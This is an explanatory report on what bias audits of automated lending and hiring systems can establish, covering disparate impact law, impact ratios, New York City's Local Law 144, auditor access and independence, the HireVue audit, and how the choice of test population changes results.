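# What Bias Audits of Lending and Hiring Systems Can and Cannot Establish

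## How automated lending and hiring decisions are made and audited

Lenders and employers use automated decision systems, software that scores, ranks, recommends or rejects applicants, to handle more applications than their staff could read. A bias audit examines whether such a system treats or affects groups of people differently. These are usually protected groups, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the lender or employer that uses it on applicants. They are often different companies, which matters when determining who is responsible for the result.

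US law has forbidden discrimination in credit for about fifty years, and for most of that time lenders have relied on algorithms to decide who gets a loan, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Hiring software came later but spread quickly. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* cites an industry survey in which 55% of US human resources leaders already used predictive algorithms.

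### From application to decision

Suppose a woman applies online for a $10,000 personal loan. The lender's system turns her form and credit file into features, the facts that a model takes as input, such as income, debts, missed payments and years of credit history. A developer has fitted the model to the records of earlier borrowers, so it gives the most weight to the features that best separated those who repaid from those who defaulted. The model estimates that she has a 9% chance of defaulting. The lender automatically approves applicants below 8%, rejects those above 12%, and sends the remaining applications, including hers, to an underwriter, who reads the file and decides.

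A group can be disadvantaged at any of these points. Repayment records cover only people whom a lender once approved, so the model has less data on a group that lenders used to turn away. A feature can also be a proxy for a characteristic that the model never receives, as a ZIP code is for race in a segregated city. Lenders look for such proxies early on. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that firms keep red, yellow and green lists of variables: red variables may not enter a model, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit.

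The choice of cutoff can also change the gap between groups. Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants from one group fall below the 8% cutoff, and 72 of every 100 from another. If the lender lowers the cutoff to 5%, those counts might drop to 60 and 42. The gap would then grow from 8 to 18 percentage points, even though the model and the applicants are the same. The underwriter may narrow or widen that gap, and a test of the scores alone would not detect either change.

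A job application usually passes through more software. An advertising algorithm determines who sees the vacancy, and Brookings notes that such algorithms can work against young women for technical jobs and against older candidates. One program extracts skills from the applicant's résumé, and another transcribes and analyses recorded answers to interview questions. Speech recognition has shown clear biases against African Americans, so transcription errors may lower some applicants' scores. A model then predicts how well each applicant would do in the job. Developers train it on some record of past workers' success, and if they use performance reviews or salaries, the model learns past managers' prejudices as well as what distinguishes competent workers.

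The last step is ranking the applicants. If a recruiter opens only the top 50 of 900 files, the applicant ranked 51st gets no human review, even where company policy requires a person to make the final decision.

Human recruiters have also shown bias. Brookings cites a well-known experiment that put white-sounding and African American-sounding names on otherwise identical résumés and found significant bias among recruiters. It also cites a 2017 analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years. An audit that measures only the software cannot establish whether it does better or worse than the people it replaced.

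### What the law forbids

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, which auditors detect in different ways. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. If a lender's model takes sex as an input and scores women lower, an auditor may find this by reading the list of inputs. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. An employer that rejects everyone with a two-year gap in their work history may exclude more women than men, and an auditor can detect this only by examining outcomes. Under the disparate impact doctrine, such a rule is unlawful unless the employer can justify it and no less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need.

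The main credit statutes are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which covers all credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages as well as home rentals and sales. The main employment statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin; separate acts cover age and disability.

Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*, a law firm's briefing, sets out the three steps of a disparate impact case under Title VII. With the work-gap rule they would run like this:

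1. **Disparity.** The plaintiff shows that a particular practice affects groups unequally. The rule lets through 50% of men and 40% of women.
2. **Justification.** The employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It might produce records in which new hires with long gaps made more errors in their first year.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a practice that works equally well with a smaller disparity, such as a short skills test that predicts errors just as accurately and passes 47% of women.

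Credit cases follow the same pattern, except that under ECOA the lender has to show that its practice meets a legitimate business need.

A comparison of group outcomes is evidence only on the first step. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) describes the second step as asking whether any given screening device measures what the job requires. A table of approval rates cannot answer that question. Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII.

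Federal agencies cut back their support for the disparate-impact doctrine in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it from the regulation that implements ECOA, effective July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* announced a legal opinion against the EEOC's hiring guidelines. The statutes remain in force, and Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read ECOA to prohibit disparate impact.

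### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A simple way to measure a disparity is to compare selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the system approves, recommends or advances. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, here 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. A similar measure in lending is called the adverse impact ratio, and lenders often compute other measures too.

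The four-fifths rule treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a gap large enough to call for scrutiny. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8. If 39 of them had advanced, it would be 0.78. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*) and which the Department of Justice now rejects. It has always been a rule of thumb, and the ratio alone cannot establish whether unlawful discrimination occurred.

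An impact ratio also applies only to one cutoff at one stage of the process. In the loan example, when the lender moves its cutoff from 8% to 5%, the ratio falls from 72 ÷ 80, or 0.9, to 42 ÷ 60, or 0.7, with no change to the model. Brookings warns that small biases in successive hiring tools could accumulate. For example, if a résumé screen, an online assessment and an interview score each pass women at 0.9 times the rate of men, each tool satisfies the four-fifths rule, but women advance through the whole process at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, times the men's rate.

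### Who carries out the audit

An internal test is one that a vendor or deployer runs on its own system. Its staff have full access to the system but may keep the results private. Amazon discovered that its résumé-analysis tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down, but the public learned of this only a few years later, from a Reuters reporter.

In a commissioned audit, the company pays an outsider and negotiates what the outsider may examine. These audits vary enormously in depth, as two early cases compared by Brookings show. HireVue, a vendor of interview software, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. ORCAA read the documentation of a single assessment and talked with staff and outside stakeholders, but did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. Pymetrics, a vendor of job assessments, gave researchers from Northeastern University its data, documentation and source code.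 The researchers examined seven models, some picked at random from those of recent clients, and generated artificial data to stress-test the code. Both sets of auditors concluded that what they had examined met a legal standard for non-discrimination, so someone who read only that conclusion could not tell which audit was more thorough.

Researchers and journalists can also audit a system without the company's help. They submit applications, or collect the experiences of people who have applied, and compare the decisions. The basic method comes from the résumé experiment with swapped names, but it tests software instead of a recruiter. These auditors can publish without anyone's permission, but they see only the system's inputs and outputs, so they often cannot tell which component caused a difference.

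A regulator's examination differs from all of these because the examiner has legal power. Bank examiners can inspect a lender's practices whether or not they suspect discrimination, and direct the lender to correct deficiencies. If the lender doesn't correct them, the examiners can escalate to formal enforcement.

### New York City's audit requirement

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year. An auditor is not independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the vendor or the employer, or has a financial interest in either. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, and the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable*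 (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the nation.

The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool only scores people and doesn't select them, the auditor uses the scoring rate instead, which is the share of a group's members who score above the median for the whole sample. The employer must then publish a summary with the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown.

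The city's rules include a worked example, in which a vendor supplies pooled data (results from several employers added together). These are some of its rows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
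| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The tool looks almost even when the results are split only by sex, as in the first two rows, but splitting them by both sex and race shows a much wider gap between white and Black men. The only ratio below 0.8 in the example is for a group of 17 women, and it would have been 0.90 if one more of them had advanced. The auditor could leave this group out, because the rules allow auditors to exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

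New York City's law on automated hiring tools sets no pass mark for bias audits. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the enforcing agency, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The employer is responsible for having an audit done, even when the vendor arranged it.

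New York City's law requires bias audits to cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can comply without examining age or disability. The law also applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. Under this definition, an employer who gives the tool's score and the recruiter's opinion equal weight seems to need no audit.

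### Testing under supervision in lending

Lenders came to test for bias under routine inspection by financial regulators. The EEOC, by contrast, enforces Title VII almost entirely in response to complaints, so an employer whose rejected applicants never suspect the software may never hear from the agency. Every participant whom Black and colleagues interviewed at a covered institution described a dedicated fair lending unit. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review," and participants credited the examinations far more than the threat of private lawsuits for the units' work.

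Lenders typically begin by deciding how deeply to test each model. Those that affect consumers most directly, such as models that approve loans or set prices, get the deepest testing. After reviewing a model's inputs, the fair lending team compares outcomes by group. It usually relies on estimates of race, because lenders generally do not have self-reported data on race outside mortgages. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates the probability of a person's race from surname and address. New York's guidance forbids using such inferred data in a hiring audit. If the team finds a disparity, it looks for a less discriminatory alternative, often by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A lender's program can therefore address all three steps of a disparate impact case, while an audit under Local Law 144 only has to measure the first.

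Not every lender's program is this thorough. Regulators never prescribed a metric or a threshold, and practice varies widely. Some firms build thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest of the accurate ones, while one bank often skips statistical testing when the inputs are ordinary credit data. Most testing covers race and sex, though the law protects other groups as well. The regime does not cover vendors of credit scores. The interviews included nobody from smaller institutions and took place before the CFPB changed its rule, so they describe large lenders when regulatory pressure was stronger than it is now. Because fair lending supervision is confidential, rejected borrowers cannot consult published ratios like those that Local Law 144 requires employers to post.

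## Setting the audit's question, access and independence

"Passed a bias audit" can refer to very different findings. One auditor may have confirmed that a vendor's code deletes applicants' names, while another may have compared a year of one employer's hiring decisions. Before testing starts, the auditor and whoever commissions the audit need to write down the claim it is meant to support, because that claim determines what the auditor has to see.

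### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The code does what the vendor says | Source code and trial runs | How real groups fare |
| 2. On a given dataset, group rates differ by no more than a stated amount | The system's outputs, each person's group, and enough people in each group | Other applicants, other cutoffs, human decisions |
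| 3. One deployer's real decisions showed no disparity in a stated period | That deployer's complete decision records, including the human steps | Other deployers, later periods, groups nobody recorded |
| 4. A disparity is justified | Proof that the scores predict job performance or repayment | Whether a fairer procedure would work as well |
| 5. No less discriminatory alternative exists | A documented search through other models, cutoffs and procedures | Alternatives outside the search |
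| 6. The use is lawful | The evidence above, plus legal analysis of every relevant duty and group | How a court would rule |

Suppose a vendor states that its résumé-ranking tool deletes names and addresses before scoring. An auditor can confirm this by reading and running the code, which would support claim 1. But a feature such as a gap in work history may still disadvantage women, and the auditor can find out whether it does only by examining outcomes.

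The auditor runs the tool on the vendor's pooled data. The tool advances 30% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.93, which supports claim 2 if the stated limit was 0.8. A warehouse operator then buys the tool and applies its own cutoff to its own applicants. It advances 120 of 400 men (30%) and 66 of 300 women (22%), a ratio of 0.73, so the vendor's figure was correct for the pooled data but did not describe this employer's results.

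The operator might defend the gap with records showing that higher-scoring recruits made fewer packing errors. Those records are evidence for claim 4, which a bias audit might not cover. Christo Wilson, the computer scientist Pymetrics hired to audit its assessments, told HR Brew (*What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, 2022) that he had not tested whether the product picked people who would be good at the job.

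If someone then removes the work-gap feature and the new model predicts errors equally well while advancing 81 of the 300 women, the ratio rises to 0.9 and claim 5 is false. Claim 5 is especially hard to prove, because a search that finds no better alternative rules out only the ones it covered. A tool that satisfies the first five claims for sex may still break the law by excluding applicants whose disability prevents them from taking a timed test.

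Not every audit needs all six claims. An employer whose records really show no disparity has nothing to justify under claims 4 and 5, at least for those groups and that period. The employer still cannot infer claim 6, because equal overall rates can hide unequal treatment. For example, a tool could reject mothers but advance other women at a higher rate than men, so that the overall rates for men and women are equal.

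### What each kind of access can show

An auditor with query access submits its own test applications and records the system's outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least this level of access. Their main reason is that the outputs come from the specific model under audit, whereas the same training data or design can produce many models that behave differently. The auditor can also test situations that have not yet arisen, and the vendor does not have to reveal its code. Queries cannot show what the developers intended or how a recruiter uses the score afterwards.

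Claim 3 depends on decision records because they show what happened to actual applicants. The records are useful only if they include the human steps and each applicant's group. New York City's rules require auditors to use historical data where enough exists, but as Cen and Alur point out, the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. An audit could therefore leave out the human steps.

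With the code and training data, an auditor can look for causes of bias. The code shows which inputs the model receives and how the components fit together. If the training data contain few successful women, the auditor has reason to test the model's predictions for women more closely. Cen and Alur treat such findings as grounds for further checks, since neither the code nor the training data determines how the finished model behaves.

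Staff and documents can explain what the other sources leave out, such as which groups the developers tested, what they found and how clients choose their cutoffs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls access to this kind of information "outside-the-box" and argues that it helps auditors design more targeted tests. Much of the information comes from people with an interest in the result, so an auditor who cannot check a statement against data should report it as the company's statement.

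### How access limits the result

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used simulated audits to test whether an auditor who sees inside a model measures bias better than one who sees only its answers. They trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, with gaps of different sizes between two groups. They then trained a second program to act as the auditor and estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries. In some runs it received only the model's predictions, and in others it also received the raw scores and the model's internal calculations.

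More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 (4 to 10 percentage points) when the auditing program was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is because a group gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from outputs and mainly needs more of them. The models had five inputs each, far fewer than a real hiring tool, and the result applies to measuring a gap, which is claim 2. It does not support withholding code from an auditor who has to explain the gap.

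The number of queries an auditor needs depends on how close the system is to the limit. Suppose a regulator tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points in approval rates, and the system approves about half of each group. If the true gap is 15 points, the auditor needs a margin of error below 10 points, which takes about 190 applicants per group. If the true gap is 6 points, the margin must be below 1 point, which takes about 19,000 applicants per group.

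Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found the same difficulty with a method designed to save queries. Their auditor examines one case at a time and, after each, recalculates how strongly the evidence favours compliance or violation. It stops when the evidence for either is strong enough or the query budget runs out. For models near the compliance limit, the audit often reached no verdict within a realistic budget. An honest auditor would have to report such a result as inconclusive, which a pass-or-fail summary does not allow.

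Access to scores as well as decisions substantially reduced the number of queries needed in some tests, but not all. However, comparing average scores can miss differences in decisions. Suppose half of group A scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1, while everyone in group B scores 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but a cutoff of 0.6 approves half of group A and nobody in group B. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore treat score comparisons as approximate substitutes for a test of decisions.

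For claim 5, lack of access can decide a lawsuit because the plaintiff bears the burden of proof. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe an invented case in which the plaintiff cannot afford to train a comparable model and asks for the training data, then the model itself. A judge refuses both requests because they would expose trade secrets. Cen and colleagues propose training as few as seven small models and extrapolating from them how fair a large model could be at a given level of accuracy. The plaintiff would still need a small sample of the training data and estimates of the model's size and of how much data the developer used. Cen and colleagues consider these requests more modest than the usual ones, but they have tested the method only on synthetic data.

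All of this assumes that the auditor is examining the system the company deploys, but the company may show the auditor a different one. Goyal and colleagues found that access to a model's internals matters most when the auditor has to check whether its answers are genuine.

### The HireVue audit

The audit HireVue commissioned from ORCAA, the firm founded by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, shows how the answer to a narrow question can become a broad reassurance. ORCAA did the work in April and May 2020 and dated its eight-page report, *Description of Algorithmic Audit*, December 15, 2020.

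ORCAA examined one use of one product, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, including college students. Software scored candidates on eight competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving, based on their recorded interview answers and performance in psychometric games. The employer then ranked the candidates by score. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest.

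ORCAA's auditors read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They asked each interviewee how the algorithm could fail and how a failure would affect them. They then worked with HireVue to rank the concerns and plan remedies. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues."

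ORCAA also wrote that this was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms" and that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall." The audit left out custom assessments, which HireVue builds around a client's own measures, such as sales or performance reviews. These assessments may well carry more risk, because such measures can reflect managers' prejudices. ORCAA accepted HireVue's word on which remedies were complete. HireVue was still studying how accents affected scores.

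The report describes HireVue's own procedure for detecting adverse impact in some detail, including the four-fifths rule and a test of statistical significance, but gives no selection rates for any group. ORCAA considered whether the scores were accurate by asking whether they matched those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. A model that closely matches its reviewers can also copy their prejudices, so this does not establish that the scores predict job performance. On the scale of six claims, the published evidence supports roughly claim 1, though it comes from documents and claim 1 would ideally be based on code.

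HireVue (2021) announced the result in a press release on January 12. It quoted the "work as advertised" sentence accurately and said that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates. But it called this "a representative use case" and left out ORCAA's warning that it might not be representative. In *Industry leadership*, a company blog post published the same day, HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga (2021), added ORCAA's statement that it had found no operational risks for clients.

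Critics objected to the announcement more than to the audit. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors algorithms for bias, said HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing and was undermining the whole field. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reported that Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused the company of a form of "ethics washing". Critics of the auditing industry also speak of "audit washing", which means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look safer than the evidence shows.

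HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied that the company had mischaracterised anything. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had been open to any type of audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case. She said the one they chose overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. She told HR Brew that her team had supplied every analysis ORCAA requested. O'Neil said she could not comment, but her colleague Jacob Appel told VentureBeat that complaints about the release reflected the lack of legal standards for audits.

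These replies answer the suspicion that HireVue hid something, but they give less support to calling the case "representative". ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a "challenging" case because auditors learn more from difficult ones, and a case picked for its difficulty is a poor basis for conclusions about the rest of the business. If ORCAA really had unlimited access, the episode also shows that access does not make an audit thorough unless the auditor uses it. The question that ORCAA and HireVue had agreed on did not require ORCAA to test the models.

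### Who chooses, pays and publishes

HireVue chose its auditor and required readers to sign a legal agreement before opening the report. Arrangements like this are normal. The Markup found that nondisclosure agreements almost always cover audit reports. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, said she had turned down work when companies demanded to review her findings before publication.

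An auditor who depends on clients has a reason to avoid upsetting them, even if nobody asks for a favourable result. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites clear precedents from other fields in which auditors were compromised because the audited company selected, paid or employed them. In financial auditing, some pressures counteract this. Brookings notes that accountants can be liable for negligence and that investors lose money when an auditor misses fraud. But rejected applicants rarely learn that an algorithm was at fault, so an auditor who misses discrimination may never hear about it. Ryan Carrier, whose organisation ForHumanity trains and certifies AI auditors, told HR Brew that audit reports amount to "a consulting gig" without independent standards.

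Commissioned audits can nevertheless find problems that outsiders cannot. HireVue's system set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little to analyse. An analysis prompted by ORCAA's audit found that this rate differed by ethnicity, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers. A journalist submitting test applications could not have found this, because the evidence was in HireVue's internal records. HireVue then began scoring the short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often videos went to a human. The report gives no figures on how those answers scored afterwards, so the change may have helped or hurt the candidates who gave them.

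Outsiders also face legal risks. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, the researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji has described companies that used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop auditors from gathering data. Many companies want no audit at all. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared that finding a problem and not fixing it would deprive the company of its "plausible deniability". A rule that further discouraged voluntary audits might leave the public with less information than it has now.

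### An experiment with the auditor's incentives

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether independence changes the results of bias audits. The best evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit and hired and paid the auditors themselves. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

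The researchers studied 473 plants over two years and randomly assigned about half to a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

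In the unreformed group, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but when engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of readings exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

The reform cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Many audit firms worked in both groups, and these firms reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest auditors. Plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some false reporting continued, with too many readings still just below the limit.

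Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most, and they caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. Bias auditors face a similar incentive, because vendors and employers also choose and pay them. But repeating the measurement is a weaker check on a bias audit. Two engineers at the same chimney should get similar readings, whereas two honest bias auditors can reach different ratios by choosing different applicants or cutoffs. A second auditor could repeat a calculation only if the company had kept the records and the version of the model that produced them.

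The penalties differ as well. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, which gave plants a strong reason to want a false pass and, once auditors reported honestly, to cut pollution. New York City's hiring law sets no pass mark, so both incentives are weaker.

The Gujarat experiment also dealt with auditors who gave false answers to a fixed question. The dispute over ORCAA's audit was about how little it set out to examine, and nobody has shown that ORCAA reported anything false. Random assignment and flat fees would not have widened the audit's scope. For bias audits, the Gujarat reforms would probably work best where a regulator or professional body first specified what every auditor must test.

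Until then, much depends on the contract. Brookings recommends that the company pay before it receives the results and have no other financial relationship with the auditor. It also recommends that the auditor keep the details of its investigation from the company and remain free to publish, with narrow exceptions for proprietary information agreed in advance. HireVue announced in a press release that it would continue to work with ORCAA on improving its products. That work is useful, but it makes the auditor harder to regard as an outsider. Someone judging a finished audit can ask what the contract said on these points and whether the fee would have covered the tests the report describes. Raji proposes going beyond contracts, with a national oversight board that would certify auditors and set the standards for their work.

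## Choosing the test population

An impact ratio depends on whom the auditor counts. The warehouse operator in the previous section got 0.73 from its own applicants, while the vendor's pooled data had given 0.93 for the same tool. An auditor first has to decide whether to use real applicants, whether to combine different jobs or lenders, which stage and period to measure, and which groups to compare.

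The fullest record of how auditors make these choices comes from New York City. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find that companies had published under Local Law 144 between July 2023 and early November 2024. They knew of no public register, so they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They also saved permanent copies, because some companies replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address.

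The search produced 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, so their findings may not apply to audits that stayed private.

### Real applicants or test data

Historical data are records of the system's decisions about real applicants, but they may include too few members of some groups, and a new tool has no historical data. When historical data are insufficient for a statistically significant audit, Local Law 144 allows test data, which it defines as any data that are not historical.

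Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type in the other 9%. Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number function in Python. If an auditor gives random scores to 1,000 invented men and 1,000 invented women, about half of each group will score above the median, and the impact ratio will be close to 1. Because the tool did not produce the scores, the result would be the same for any tool.

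Another audit used test data that produced equal selection rates for every group. A third used only test data, and its dashboard marked every result green, for "clear". Readers of an audit based on test data should therefore find out who created the applications, how closely they resemble the real applications the employer receives, and whether the tool itself scored them.

Historical data can also mislead if someone chooses which records to include. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with Local Law 144. One auditor said that the city's guidance hardly discusses sampling, and that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described clients who were "frugal" with their data and gave full access only after the first results indicated a problem. If the first batch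 had looked clean, the auditor might never have seen the rest. Auditors can reduce this risk by requesting every record from a stated period and comparing the total with an independent count, such as the number of applications in the employer's recruitment system.

### One job or many

Suppose an employer uses the same tool to screen applicants for two jobs:

| | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
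|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job B | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 440 of 800 (55%) | 0.91 |
| Pooled | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 0.95 |

Job A has a large disparity, but it disappears in the pooled data because most Black applicants applied for job B, where they did slightly better than White applicants. If Black applicants had advanced at the White rate in each job, 120 would have advanced for job A instead of 80, and 400 for job B instead of 440. The surplus in job B does not help the 40 people who missed out on job A, but it cancels the shortfall in the total, so an auditor who added up the differences within each job would also find no disparity.

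Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a gap between groups that exists in neither job. Suppose the tool advances 80% of applicants for job C and 20% for job D, with the same rates for men and women within each job. If 800 men and 200 women apply for job C, and 200 men and 800 women apply for job D, the pooled rates are 68% for men and 32% for women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.47, even though the two rates are equal within each job. The pooled figure may still be a reason to ask why so few women applied for job C, but it does not show that the tool favours men.

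Auditors still have good reasons to pool data, mainly to increase the sample size. If a job has only 12 Black applicants and 3 of them advance, their selection rate is 25%. If the White rate is 35%, the ratio of the two rates is 0.71. It would have been 0.95 if one more Black applicant had advanced. Combining 20 similar jobs might give the auditor 240 Black applicants, and one decision would then hardly change the result. Pooling also protects privacy. If a published table shows that the only Native American woman who applied for a job failed the screening, her colleagues may be able to work out who she is.

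Pooling data across jobs makes most sense when the jobs use the same model and cutoff and attract similar applicants. Local Law 144 allows much broader pools that span different employers and types of job. According to Groves and colleagues, an employer that relies on pooled data has to contribute its own. But Gerchick and colleagues point out that the contribution may be very small, and that an employer could in theory rely on an audit containing none of its data. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit, and 62% of the audits did not identify the job.

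The researchers also found identical results in audits posted by different employers, which they call "silent duplicates". Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all produced by DCI Consulting Group, seemed to include results from the same analyses. The employers may have relied on the same pooled data, which would be legal, but an applicant to JetBlue could easily mistake the figures for a description of JetBlue's own hiring.

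Pooled results can hide disparities in individual jobs. Pymetrics published aggregated audits showing no measurable bias, but a later study that examined each position separately found racial disparities, HR Dive reported. An auditor can reduce this risk by publishing the pooled result alongside separate results for every job with enough applicants. For jobs with fewer applicants, the auditor can check each job's results privately and report any that differ sharply from the rest.

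### Which stage and which period

The result also depends on where in the hiring process the auditor starts counting. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. The online form rejects anyone who cannot work nights, which removes 50 men and 200 women. A ranking tool then advances half of the remaining applicants, 225 men and 150 women. For the ranking tool alone, the impact ratio is 1.0. Among everyone who applied, 45% of men and 30% of women advance, a ratio of 0.67. The vendor needs the ratio for the ranking tool to judge its product, but the employer needs the ratio for all applicants to see how its hiring process affects women.

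The auditor should also use the employer's actual cutoff, which may be far above the median that New York City uses to calculate scoring rates. Suppose a tool scores 200 men and 200 women, and 104 men and 96 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 40, and 26 of them are men and 14 are women, the ratio is 0.54. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores for this reason.

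The meaning of "selected" also needs checking for each tool. The researchers' sample included a plagiarism detector and an image analysis system from HackerRank, a vendor of coding tests. Applicants would not want either tool to select them, so a low selection rate could be good for a group. The researchers left both tools out of their analysis of impact ratios.

A longer period gives the auditor more applicants but may combine results from before and after a change. Suppose that from January to June an employer advances 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.95. It then raises its cutoff, and from July to December it advances 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.70. The ratio for the whole year is 0.86, so an annual audit would miss the drop. Splitting the data wherever the model or cutoff changed is better, even if it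 leaves fewer applicants in each part.

A new audit can also rely on old data. The researchers found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones, while others added newer data or replaced the old data. Without a version number for the tool, it was hard to tell whether a change in the ratios came from the tool, the applicants or the choice of data.

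### What the New York audits reported

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. A full audit can report 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for their combinations), and some may fall below 0.8 by chance, especially in small groups. The 53% figure therefore does not mean that half of the tools discriminate unlawfully.

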